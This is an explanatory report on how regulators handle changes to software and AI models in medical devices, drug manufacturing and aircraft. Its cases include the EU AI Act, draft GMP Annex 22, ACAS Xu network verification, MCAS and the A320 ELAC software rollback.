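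Article 3(23) of the EU's AI Act defines a *substantial modification* as a change made after an AI system goes on sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alter its intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system that undergoes a substantial modification needs a new assessment. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider determined and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications, an exemption that works much like a US change plan.

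The exemption would not cover the original swap. A "substantial modification" is a change to an AI system, and under the Act's preamble, software that only follows rules written by people is not an AI system. If the old coach only followed such rules, replacing it with the new model would create an AI system rather than modify one. The supplier would then need a first assessment under the Act, with no earlier AI Act assessment in which it could have planned the change. The high-risk duties would apply only if device law also required a notified body to review the coach.

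These duties are not yet in force for medical devices. The Act as adopted in 2024 scheduled them to start on 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to 2 August 2028 at the latest. Under either date, a supplier that makes the swap in December 2026 does not have to meet the high-risk duties, but it must make sure users know they are dealing with an AI system, because the transparency rules in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. The Act also exempts high-risk systems sold before a cut-off date unless their design later changes significantly, which gives suppliers a reason to make the swap early.

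### Four versions of the swap

The result depends on which change the supplier makes. The answers in the table apply if notified bodies review the coach and the AI Act's high-risk duties have begun. They are interpretations, because neither the FDA nor an EU authority has ruled on such a product.

| Change to the sleep coach | US change plan | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| A learned model picks from the 200 approved replies | Plausible, because specialists can read every possible reply and a test can measure wrong choices | Review under device law, and a first assessment under the AI Act |
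| A generative model writes the replies | Very unlikely; the supplier should file a new 510(k) | The same two reviews, with much more to prove |
| After that clearance, the supplier retrains the generative model | Possible, if the plan names the change and FDA accepts the tests | Not a substantial modification if the supplier planned it in the first assessment |
| The host replaces the model without notice | Outside the plan, so probably a new 510(k) | A substantial modification if it affects compliance or the intended purpose |

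The first two rows show that learning alone doesn't cause the difficulty. A learned model that chooses among approved replies can still send the wrong one, but the supplier can describe the change precisely and set a limit on errors. Both are much harder when the model composes text.

### The case for advance plans and the case against

The best argument for change plans is that patients get improvements sooner. Healthcare Dive describes the plans as a solution to "locked" algorithms, which can't adapt over time. Waiting for a new filing can also harm patients if their current monitor misses more arrhythmias than the updated version would. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce similarly warns that a poorly calibrated framework for generative devices could delay access to useful tools. The Chamber represents device makers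 and model developers, so it has an interest in lighter rules, but it says the framework could be too loose as well as too strict.

Change plans also leave a better record. With a plan for its 2019 adjustment, iRhythm would have tested the new algorithm on patients' recordings against limits FDA had already accepted. An inspector could then have compared the release with the plan, which would have left less room for dispute than deciding whether a change "could significantly affect" safety.

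However, a plan binds only a company that asks for one. Tessa apparently had no FDA filing to attach a plan to. A company that wrongly decides its change needs no filing will not see a need for a plan either. The ordinary 510(k) rule still applies to that company, but FDA has to discover the change before it can enforce the rule, which took nearly three years in iRhythm's case.

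## Drug manufacturing: the European proposal to bar generative models from critical uses

Drug factories rely on software to control reactor temperatures, store batch records and sort complaints from pharmacists. If the software passes a contaminated batch, the company may ship it. Drug makers therefore have to validate such software under rules called good manufacturing practice (GMP). In July 2025 European regulators proposed to bar generative models from the most important uses of this software. The proposal was still a draft in early November 2026, and regulators had begun to reconsider it over the previous year.

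### Validated software that the supplier can update

The current rule is the European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), part of the EU's GMP guidelines. A manufacturer must validate each application, make changes only under a defined procedure, and re-examine the system periodically, including its upgrade history. If another company supplies or maintains the software, the manufacturer and that company need a formal agreement that states the supplier's responsibilities.

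These duties are easiest to meet when the software runs on the manufacturer's own computers, because staff can keep using version 4.1 while colleagues test version 4.2 on a spare machine. An online service usually runs the same version for many customers, and the supplier decides when to replace it. The manufacturer may learn of a new version on the day its staff start using it, but must still show an inspector that the system is validated. The European drug makers' federation, EFPIA, asked regulators for "more clarity on roles, responsibilities, and accountability" when companies buy software this way. In Australia, the inspectors Baldwin and Maksoud (2025), in *Computerised Systems*, listed cloud systems, outside providers and AI together as matters for future consideration.

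The 2011 annex defines off-the-shelf software as a product "whose fitness for use is demonstrated by a broad spectrum of users". This definition fits online services badly. Thousands of companies may have used a service for years, but their experience doesn't demonstrate the fitness of a version that the supplier released this morning.

### Which models the draft would allow

The European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* covered drafts of a revised Annex 11, a revised chapter on documentation, and a new Annex 22 on AI. A working group of inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote the drafts with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), whose members include regulators from outside Europe.

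PIC/S's draft *Annex 22*, on AI, covers learned models in "critical" uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

| Kind of model | Critical uses | Other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen parameters, and identical outputs for identical inputs | Allowed, if the company meets the annex's conditions | Outside the annex |
| Keeps learning in service ("dynamic") | Should not be used | Not addressed |
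| May give different outputs for identical inputs ("probabilistic") | Should not be used | Not addressed |
| Generative models and large language models | Should not be used | Allowed, if qualified staff are responsible for making sure the outputs are suitable |

The last exclusion doesn't quite follow from the two before it, although the draft presents it as a consequence of them. As Thinking Machines showed, an operator can freeze a language model and make it give identical outputs for identical inputs. Such a model would meet both conditions, but the draft would still exclude it by name. A frozen model that misses every cracked vial would also meet both conditions, so the draft's testing requirements matter more than these conditions do.

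### Test data, changes and human review

Under the draft, test data must cover common and rare cases, with enough examples in each subgroup to measure performance reliably. As in a US change plan, a model's developers must not have access to the test data. The company must record when and how many times it used the data, presumably because developers who test repeatedly on the same examples can end up tuning the model to them. If a company is too small to separate developers from staff with access to the test data, someone who may have seen the data can work on the model only alongside a colleague who hasn't.

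An expert in the manufacturing process sets the pass marks before testing begins, and the model must do at least as well as whatever it replaces. This second requirement is hard to apply because, as the consultant Drapeau (2026) points out in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, most companies have never measured how often their staff make mistakes at the same task.

Change control covers the model, the system around it and the process it is used in. The manufacturer must evaluate every change, including a change to the physical objects that the model examines, and must fully justify a decision not to retest. If a model inspects vials through a camera, a new kind of glass would require an evaluation even if the software stayed the same. This is broader than the US test for devices, which is whether a change "could significantly affect" safety. But the manufacturer still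 makes the decision and writes the justification, as iRhythm did in its letter to file. The manufacturer must also have effective ways to detect unauthorised changes to the model.

A company can test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision, but it then has to monitor that person's training and consistency as it would for any manual process. It must also keep records of the reviews, and for some uses it may have to check every output.

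Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* describes a case in which people checked every output and still missed a serious fault. The consultant Sachin Bhandari advised a European drug company that had built an AI tool to rate deviations (departures from approved procedures) by risk. The quality team approved each rating, but when they compared several months of ratings by site, they found that one site's deviations had always been rated medium or low. The model had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, while this one did packaging. It gave a low or medium rating whenever words such as "sterile" were missing, even to some high-risk deviations. Bhandari doesn't name the company or give any numbers, but the explanation is believable, because a reviewer who sees one rating at a time can't notice a pattern across hundreds.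 The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site.

### What the revised Annex 11 adds about suppliers

Under the revised draft of PIC/S's *Annex 11*, a manufacturer that relies on a supplier's testing "remains fully responsible" for it. Depending on the risk, the manufacturer must audit the supplier or assess it thoroughly, and it must be able to produce and explain the supplier's documents at its own site. Any significant change that may affect product quality, patient safety or data integrity requires new validation. Periodic reviews must include a check for undocumented changes and consideration of the combined effect of several changes.

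The most useful clause against silent substitution requires the manufacturer and supplier to agree by contract on how the supplier releases new versions and on the manufacturer's "possibility to test these prior to release". NEDA apparently had no such agreement for Tessa. The clause is fairly weak, since it sets no notice period and gives the manufacturer no right to refuse an update. A contract that allowed two days in a test environment might satisfy it.

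The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025) asked the regulators to delete the whole supplier section, arguing that it repeats the general GMP chapter on outsourcing and contains nothing specific to computer systems. Duplicate rules can become inconsistent over time, but the section's clause about testing new software versions is plainly specific to computer systems.

ISPE also wanted manufacturers to be able to refer to a supplier's requirements document instead of approving and keeping their own, because copies introduce errors. That would save work, but if a supplier quietly changed both the product and its description, a manufacturer without an earlier copy would have nothing to compare them with. ISPE also wanted to restore the 2011 duty to keep an up-to-date list of all relevant systems, which the draft had dropped.

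### Will the exclusion survive?

At a meeting in February 2026, EMA (2026) reported that the AI draft had attracted about 1,300 comments and that the agency expected to publish the final document by the end of the year. Industry associations at the meeting asked for a more flexible approach that could allow generative models in critical uses, but the regulators took no position.

They then held a two-day workshop on 30 June and 1 July. According to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* event page, the consultation had suggested support for allowing generative models, and the agency wanted evidence about guardrails, the controls that prevent or contain a model's errors. It asked experts whether, for some critical decisions, no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough.

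Drapeau concluded in August that the ban may not survive, because regulators would be unlikely to spend two days on guardrails for a technology they did not intend to reconsider. Drapeau acknowledges inferring this from how institutions behave and that EMA has not said it. At the time, the inspectors' work plan was to send the European Commission a final text in the last quarter of 2026. On 4 November, Pharmaceutical Online still described Annex 22 as a consultation draft whose wording could change.

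ISPE's main objection is that risk comes in degrees, while the draft has only two categories. Its comments on the AI draft (ISPE, 2025) also say that the draft does not explain what counts as a "direct impact", so cautious companies may treat almost everything as critical. ISPE wants regulators to allow generative models wherever a company can justify them, and warns that a ban would hold back innovation. IFPMA's *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* (2026), from the drug industry's international federation, calls the draft very prescriptive and restrictive. The federation worries about the rule's reach, because EU annexes have more force than guidance and other PIC/S members might adopt it. It also suggests that plans with performance criteria fixed in advance, like the US change plans for devices, could one day cover models that keep learning.

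Another argument is that people vary too. IFPMA thinks regulators may hold software to a higher standard than the staff it replaces, and Drapeau notes that GMP has always managed human variability through training, procedures and named responsibility. This is a good answer to the objection that a language model's wording varies, but a poor one to undisclosed changes, because an employer knows when one inspector replaces another, while the customer of a hosted model may not know that the host has replaced it. Drapeau largely accepts this. Under Drapeau's scheme, a company qualifies a particular person to use a particular version of a system for a particular task, and must reassess that qualification when the supplier makes a material update, so the scheme works only if the company hears about the update.

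Although Drapeau thinks the ban matters little in the end, the same article contains the strongest case for it. Four of the draft's controls are hard to apply to a language model:

- **Independent test data.** A company can't inspect the text that a commercial model learned from, so Drapeau calls independence "unprovable". That goes too far for confidential records. The draft lets companies collect test data after training has ended, and a complaint that arrived last week can't have been in the training data of a model frozen last year. The supplier would have to prove when it froze the model.
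- **Explanations.** When a company asks a language model why it gave an answer, it gets more generated text, which may not describe what actually produced the answer.
- **Confidence scores.** A model can assign high probability to a false sentence. This matters less when the model only picks a label, because the company can check the model's confidence against complaints whose correct label it knows. ISPE proposes such a measure, the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the stated probabilities and what turned out to be true.
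- **Version control.** A host can change the model's parameters, its hidden instructions or its safety filters without the customer seeing any of it.

Better statistics can't solve the last problem, and human review may not either. IFPMA concedes that oversight tends to weaken as people come to accept a system's output without checking it. EMA asked the workshop's experts how manufacturers could track changes in cloud-based supply chains, so it evidently hadn't settled the question. If the regulators drop the exclusion, requiring the host to fix the model's version and announce any change would protect manufacturers better than the determinism test does.

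### FDA's guidance on software assurance

FDA finalized its guidance on computer software assurance in September 2025. The guidance covers the same kind of software, for production and quality records, but it is written for medical device makers. Drug makers can still borrow its method.

It excludes no type of model. The manufacturer identifies what each software function is for and asks whether a failure could foreseeably compromise safety. If so, the function needs more rigorous testing, usually with written scripts. For a lower-risk function, testers may simply explore the software and look for faults. The manufacturer can count the supplier's testing as evidence. It records the intended use, the risk decision, the tests and the results.

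Under this approach, a company could use a language model where the European draft would forbid it. But the approach depends on the company knowing what it is assessing. Someone who believes a function follows a list of keywords will test for missing keywords and won't think to check whether rephrasing a complaint changes the result.

The FDA's closest counterpart for drugs is its January 2025 draft guidance on AI. Drapeau describes it as a seven-step assessment of whether a model is credible for a defined use, and it has no general ban on generative models either.

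### The Purolea letter

FDA has already warned one drug maker about relying on AI, though in that case no supplier had replaced any software. Purolea Cosmetics Lab made homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, including products labelled for shingles and genital herpes. FDA inspected it in October 2025 and sent the warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), on 2 April.

Purolea used AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and master production records. FDA held that nobody had properly reviewed these documents, in violation of 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes a drug maker's quality unit responsible for approving them. The investigators also found that Purolea had shipped drugs without first validating its manufacturing process. The company replied that it hadn't known validation was legally required because this never appeared in the AI agent's output.

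The AI was one of many problems at Purolea. Investigators saw insects and filth in the facility, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes. FDA doesn't report that anyone was injured. Purolea stopped making drugs, and FDA told the company that if it resumed, any AI output used for GMP work must be "reviewed and cleared by an authorized human representative" of its quality unit.

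The law firm DLA Piper says in *FDA Warning Letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) that the letter to Purolea was the first time FDA had cited a drug maker for improper reliance on AI in its GMP duties. The firm stresses that FDA doesn't prohibit AI for this work, and advises companies to check the terms on validation and change management in their contracts with AI vendors. Purolea knew it was using AI and could have arranged a review, unlike a manufacturer whose supplier adds a model without telling it.

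### A language model that sorts complaints

Suppose a drug maker uses an online service to sort complaints. A fixed rule marks a complaint as urgent if it contains any of 60 words, such as "cracked", "mould" or "smell". The quality unit reads urgent complaints the same day and the rest within three weeks. The supplier then replaces the rule with a language model that labels each complaint either "urgent" or "routine".

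The swap might well help. The complaint "There are white bits floating in the vial" contains none of the 60 words, so the old rule would leave it for up to three weeks, while a language model would probably mark it as urgent. But the model could do worse than the rule on complaints that sound harmless, such as "the pen clicks but feels lighter than usual".

Suppose the company tests both versions on 300 complaints that its experts consider urgent, 40 of them about injection pens.

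| | Old rule | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Injection pens (40) | 36 caught (90%) | 24 caught (60%) |
| Everything else (260) | 234 caught (90%) | 255 caught (98%) |
| All urgent complaints (300) | 270 caught (90%) | 279 caught (93%) |

The model looks better overall but misses 16 of the 40 complaints about pens, while the rule missed four. The European draft requires subgroup testing to expose this kind of result. The company would also need to include routine complaints in its test, since a model that marked everything as urgent would catch all 300.

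The company's use of the model determines whether the draft would allow it. A three-week delay could leave a contaminated product on sale, so the use is probably critical. If staff read every complaint on the day it arrived and the label only set the order, the company could argue that the impact was indirect. The answers below are interpretations, because no regulator has ruled on this example.

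| Rules | Notice from the supplier | Tests | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex 11 of 2011, in force | Whatever the formal agreement provides | Those that a documented risk assessment justifies | Change record, validation report, upgrade history |
| European drafts, critical use | Agreed release process and a chance to test first | No result would be good enough, because the model is a language model | The change evaluation and the decision not to use the model |
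| European drafts, non-critical use | The same | In proportion to risk, with qualified staff responsible for the outputs | Updated requirements, validation evidence |
| FDA's drug rules | No set form, so the manufacturer has to arrange it | Enough to show that the quality unit still sees the complaints it must review | Complaint files and the quality unit's decisions |
| FDA's software assurance guidance, if the company made devices | No set form | Rigorous testing if a missed complaint could compromise safety | Intended use, risk decision, tests and results |

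FDA's drug rules include a separate regulation on complaints, 21 CFR 211.198. It requires procedures under which the quality unit reviews any complaint that may mean a drug failed its specifications. If the model left such a complaint in a queue that the quality unit never read, the manufacturer would be in breach whatever its supplier had told it. (The EU's device rules and AI Act would probably not treat the sorter as a medical device, so their tests for modified devices wouldn't apply.)

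Suppose the release note says only "improved classification". A careful manufacturer should still act, because it relies on the software for classification and, under the revised Annex 11, the need for new validation depends on the possible effect of a change, whatever the technology. But the note reads as though the supplier had added a few keywords to the list. A busy quality team might rerun its ten standard complaints, each containing one of the keywords, and the model would probably pass all ten. The team would then approve the update without testing the pens, asking who hosts the model, or knowing that the draft annex, if adopted, would bar the model from this use.

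An adequate note would give the date a language model replaced the rule, the model's name and version, its results for each kind of complaint, and whether the host can change it. The date matters most if something goes wrong. A manufacturer that discovers the problem with pens six months later has to reread every complaint the model marked as routine. If it doesn't know when the model replaced the rule, it has to go back to the last day it can prove the old rule was still running.

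## Aircraft software: certification of changes and a neural network for collision avoidance

The drug maker in that example could not tell when its supplier had replaced the rule. An airline rarely has this problem, because a flight computer carries a part number that identifies its software version. Aviation rules also tie requirements, code and tests together more closely than the medical and drug rules do, and a learned model can't satisfy all of those aviation rules as written. The best-studied example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Researchers openly proposed storing its advice in neural networks. Two conventional software changes, on the Boeing 737 MAX and the Airbus A320, tested the same controls in service.

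### From requirement to code to test

Developers of airborne software in the United States and Europe normally follow the DO-178C standard. It sets five levels of rigour, from A, for software whose failure could cause a crash, to E, for software with no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives and level D has 26.

Suppose a warning must sound if an aircraft is below 800 feet with its wheels up. The developer writes this as a requirement, refines it until a programmer could write the code without further information, and records which lines of code implement it. This record, called traceability, must link every requirement to code and every piece of code to a requirement. Testers then write tests from the requirement, for example at 799, 800 and 801 feet.

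Finally, the developer measures which code the tests have run. At level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Three tests show this for the wheel warning. It sounds when the aircraft is low with its wheels up, and stays silent when the aircraft is high with its wheels up or low with its wheels down.

Suppose a programmer adds a line that silences the warning at one airport. Every test of the requirement might still pass. But the line implements no requirement and no test has run it, so the developer must justify or remove it. A company that followed this procedure would also notice a model added beside the sleep coach's rules.

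DO-178C doesn't establish that the requirement itself is safe. If 800 feet is too low for a useful warning, the software can meet every objective and still warn too late. Engineers have to find that mistake in a separate safety assessment of the aircraft and its systems.

### Change classes and the configuration record

Under a US regulation, 14 CFR 21.93, a change to an approved aircraft design is minor if it has "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. All other changes are major. The European rule is very similar.

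A major change normally needs the regulator's approval. An approved design company can often classify a change as minor and approve it itself, using procedures the regulator has accepted. Makers of separately approved equipment, such as collision-avoidance units, can also make minor changes themselves. If a change is so extensive that it requires an almost complete new investigation of the equipment's compliance, the maker must apply for a new approval and give the unit a new model number.

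The developer supports the classification with a change impact analysis, tracing the change through the requirements, code and tests and assessing its effects on timing, memory and other systems. As with FDA's letter to file, the company that wants the change usually makes the first decision. But "no appreciable effect" looks like a stricter condition for avoiding review than FDA's test, which is whether a change could *significantly* affect safety or effectiveness.

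DO-178C also requires a *software configuration index*, which identifies the program installed on the aircraft, the version of every source and data file used to build it, and the build instructions. A companion index identifies the compiler and other tools. The configuration index resembles a software bill of materials, but an engineer can also use it to rebuild the same program years later.

### Where a learned component breaks the chain

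Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe machine-learning functions as "inferred from data rather than hard-coded from requirements". This is a problem for DO-178C because its checks start from requirements. The table shows how far a neural network with frozen parameters could satisfy those checks.

| What DO-178C asks for | What a frozen network can offer |
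|---|---|
| Requirements detailed enough to write the code from | Available for the program that does the arithmetic, but not for the parameters, which come from training |
| A trace from each piece of code to a requirement | The same |
| Tests based on requirements | Possible, but a correct answer for one input says little about the next |
| Tests that exercise all the code | Easy to achieve, and almost meaningless |
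| Identification of the exact version | Fully possible, since the parameters are a file like any other |

The fourth row is the most misleading. If a network replaced the rule for the wheel warning, the same short piece of code would multiply and add numbers for every input. A few tests would run all of that code, so the report would show full coverage even if the network failed to give the warning at 640 feet.

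A developer could try to treat a neural network's parameters as configuration data, which DO-178C allows developers to manage separately from the code. The developer would then have to show that the data are correct, but an individual parameter has no correct value to check it against.

### A two-gigabyte table and 45 small networks

ACAS Xu is part of ACAS X, a family of systems designed to replace the collision-avoidance equipment now required on large airliners. For each encounter with another aircraft (the "intruder"), ACAS Xu selects one of five horizontal advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. It looks up a score for each advisory in a table and selects the one with the best score.

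The designers calculated the scores from a mathematical model of how encounters develop rather than fitting them to data, so the table is not a learned model. It covers about 120 million combinations of distance, direction, speed and other variables, with five scores for each. Even after the designers shrank it by a factor of 180, it took up more than 2 gigabytes. To fit on older aircraft computers, it would have to be under about 120 megabytes.

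Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a neural network to reproduce the table's scores in 2.4 megabytes, about a thousandth of the table's size. With ordinary training, the network preserved only 72 to 74 percent of the table's turning advisories, because the best and second-best scores are often so close that a tiny error can change the advice. Penalising the network more heavily for errors that could change the advice raised the figure to between 90 and 94 percent.

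The network's advice differed from the table's in 2.02 percent of the table's situations, or about 2.4 million. Yet 1.5 million simulated encounters produced fewer near mid-air collisions with the network (1.27 per 10,000 encounters) than with the table (1.55). The table treats each real situation as the nearest one it has stored, whereas the network blends smoothly between stored situations, which sometimes makes its advice better where the two disagree.

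The network took 50 times as long as the table to produce an answer. To get answers faster, the researchers replaced it with 45 small networks, each covering one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. They had also updated the table by then. The next comparison used 10 million simulated encounters.

| | Updated table | First 45 networks | Final 45 networks |
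|---|---|---|---|
| Near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters | 1.47 | 1.85 | 1.45 |
| Chance of an alert | 67.1% | 56.7% | 65.1% |
| Chance that the advice reverses direction | 2.7% | 4.8% | 3.1% |
| Chance that "clear of conflict" interrupts an alert | 9.7% | 7.0% | 8.0% |

The first 45 networks had 25 percent more near-collisions than the table, although a single network built in much the same way had done better than the previous table. Anyone who had relied on that earlier result would have installed a more dangerous system. The final networks did about as well as the table. They had roughly 20 fewer near-collisions in 10 million encounters, a difference that may be due to chance.

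One cause of the problem was outside the part being replaced. ACAS Xu adjusts the table's scores during flight, for example to stop it from ending a strong turn too early. The new training method had widened the gap between the best score and the others, so the same adjustments changed the networks' advice less often and no longer worked as intended. Julian and colleagues had to retrain the networks to account for the adjustments. A change impact analysis is supposed to find this kind of dependency, but here simulations revealed it.

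### What Reluplex proved

Even 10 million simulations leave gaps between the situations tested. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tried to close some of these gaps with proofs. Their method treats a network as a system of equations and searches for any input that breaks a stated rule. If the search finishes without finding one, the rule holds for every input in the range searched.

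The search is hard because each network has 300 units that either pass a number on or replace it with zero, which in principle gives 2³⁰⁰ combinations to examine. Reluplex avoids most of them by working out that many units can be in only one of the two states for the inputs being checked. The researchers checked ten properties, some on a single network and some on many.

| Property | Networks | Result |
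|---|---|---|
| "Clear of conflict" scores well if the intruder is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41; no answer in time for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scored advice | 36 | Proved for 1; broken by 35 |
| No "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead (two properties) | 42 for each | Proved for all |
| No strong turn if vertical separation is large | 1 | No answer in time |
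| After "weak left" and with large vertical separation, only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Broken |
| Four other properties | 1 for each | Proved |

Reluplex checked 171 combinations of network and property. It proved that the property held in 130, found counterexamples in 36 and ran out of time on five. Checking the first property alone took about 110 hours of computing.

Katz and colleagues considered the 35 failures on one property acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice. That may be right, but a developer who drops a requirement after a failed test should record the reasons carefully. The other counterexample was a real disagreement with the table, which simulations had also shown, and the team planned to retrain that network. Retraining changes the parameters, so any proof about the old network would not apply to the new one.

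The proofs have two further limits. Reluplex used ordinary computer arithmetic, and its developers say that rounding errors prevent a full guarantee. Also, proving ten sensible properties doesn't prove that aircraft won't collide. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from collisions to see whether the system could reach them. They found the early networks unsafe even when they assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and an intruder that flies straight. Their finding doesn't show that the table would have avoided the same collisions.

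### Keeping the table where the network is unproven

Damour and colleagues (2021) proposed a hybrid of the network and the table in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*. They divided the possible situations into boxes and used proof tools to check whether the network's advice agreed with the table's throughout each box. If the tools could not confirm this, the system kept the table's entries for that box. In flight, the system uses the table if the current situation falls in one of these stored boxes, and the network otherwise.

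*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this on a slice of the problem with two fixed speeds and no time left before the loss of vertical separation, which gave 304,000 boxes. The two best networks agreed with the table 95.4 and 95.8 percent of the time, and the stored remainders took up only 162 and 39 kilobytes. The researchers have since built an open-source version for two simplified systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents.

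Christensen and colleagues compared their networks with the original table at every point on its grid, which meant 53,792 points for each of 40 turning networks and about 4 million for each of nine climbing networks. In the best designs, the networks were right at 97 percent or more of the points, and a small table handled the rest, so the combined system matches the original at every grid point. The combined system is almost a thousand times smaller than the original for turning and more than ten times smaller for climbing.

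Checking every point on the grid does not guarantee correct behavior between the points, where real aircraft also fly. The boxes used by Damour and colleagues cover those spaces, but the researchers checked only one part of the problem. In both designs, "correct" also means matching the original table, so the hybrid would reproduce any mistake in it.

The hybrid restores much of what DO-178C needs. Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022) built a certification argument for it in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*. Nobody can trace an individual parameter to a requirement, but the table can serve as a complete specification, and a developer can compare the whole component with it. This works because the old system has an output for every possible input. No such table exists for a chatbot. Tessa appears to have reversed the hybrid's division of work, with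 the untested model answering what the scripts didn't cover.

A neural network may not be necessary. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) explores a data structure that saves space by storing repeated patterns once and can reproduce a table exactly. If an exact method fits in the available memory, it avoids most of the certification problem, and a developer would need a good reason to choose an approximation such as a neural network.

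### MCAS: a change that part of the regulator didn't know about

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some manoeuvres they tend to push the nose up. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), fixed-rule software that pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail.

MCAS originally acted only at high speed, and only when both the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) and the g-force were high. It could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, dropped the g-force condition and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. A single faulty angle-of-attack sensor could now trigger it, and it could act again after the pilots had corrected the first movement.

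Two aircraft crashed after faulty sensor readings activated MCAS repeatedly. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 157. Several official inquiries examined how the change had passed:

- The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certification documents detailing the 2016 change. FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training said they did not.
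- The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of regulators from several countries, found in 2019 that the documents Boeing submitted never evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function.
- The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that Boeing had tested how pilots reacted to an unwanted MCAS movement without simulating the sensor failure that would cause it. In a real failure, pilots would face several other alarms at the same time.
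- Indonesian investigators of the Lion Air crash listed the reliance on a single sensor and the lack of guidance about MCAS in manuals and training among nine contributing factors. Others included a wrongly calibrated sensor and the crew's handling of the emergency.

In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that sets training requirements. A jury later acquitted one of the pilots of fraud.

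Some people at the FAA had the information, but it didn't reach those whose decisions depended on it, so asking whether "the regulator" knew is too broad a question. Airlines and pilots learned of MCAS only after the first crash.

The inquiries place the main failure in Boeing's assumptions and safety assessment, not in the coding. MCAS appears to have done what its requirements specified, so the DO-178C checks could all have passed. The rules on major and minor changes would not have helped much, because Boeing changed MCAS before the FAA certified the 737 MAX in 2017. When Boeing quadrupled how far MCAS could move the stabilizer and removed one of its two triggers, it should have reopened the safety assessment and given the FAA's engineers the result. Since 2020, US law has required manufacturers to disclose to the FAA the workings and failure modes of any system that moves critical flight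 controls without a pilot's command.

### The A320's return to earlier software

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 was cruising in smooth air at 35,000 feet when its nose dropped. BEA, the French accident investigation agency, says in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue* that the drop lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The drop probably happened as control passed between two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which move surfaces on the tail and wings. The aircraft lost about 100 feet and 22 people had minor injuries, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026).

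Airbus suspected a recent software version, L104. On 28 November, it told airlines in *Alert Operators Transmission A27N022-25* (2025) that one type of ELAC running L104 was vulnerable to solar flares. It instructed them to reinstall the earlier version, L103+, before each affected aircraft's next flight. European and US regulators made this compulsory the same day.

The cause is still uncertain. A high-energy particle can flip a single bit in a computer's memory, and good designs protect against this. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026) describes working on A380 landing-gear software that kept three copies of each critical value so that it could detect and repair a damaged one. Daniels, who helped write DO-178C, suspects that L104 introduced a function without enough protection of this kind, but calls that a guess. In July 2026, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive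 2026-0134* (2026) still described the computer's malfunction only as a possible contributing factor.

Regulators could act before anyone had established the cause because they knew which software version to remove. Airbus listed the modifications that had installed L104, which narrowed the search. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covers 2,007 US-registered aircraft, of which only about 550 might need work. On each of those, a mechanic read the part numbers of both computers. For computers that could accept new software by upload, a number ending in 9118 meant L104 and one ending in 9117 meant L103+. To remove L104, the mechanic loaded L103+ on the first computer, checked its part number, and did the same on the second. Older computers had to be replaced. The FAA estimated three hours of labour per aircraft, costing $255 before parts.

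Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reported soon afterwards that fewer than 100 of about 6,000 potentially affected aircraft worldwide still needed the change. The reversal also depended on two facts: L103+ was available and already approved, and Airbus had established that earlier versions did not have the weakness.

L104 had its own part number and approval, but these records did not reveal the fault, and L104 came under suspicion only after people were hurt. Airbus' list of modifications describes L104 as supporting a programme called "Safety Beyond Standard", so airlines presumably lost some intended improvement when they went back to the older version. EASA's July 2026 directive lets airlines install later versions that Airbus has approved, as long as they are not L104.

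The public documents also do not make clear which company wrote the suspect function, or whether Airbus had classed L104 as a major or a minor change. Daniels says the French company Thales developed the computer. But a post in an online discussion among safety engineers, *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, quotes Thales as telling Reuters that it was not responsible for the software behind the function. An airline could fix its aircraft without knowing who wrote the function, because the part number identified the software version.

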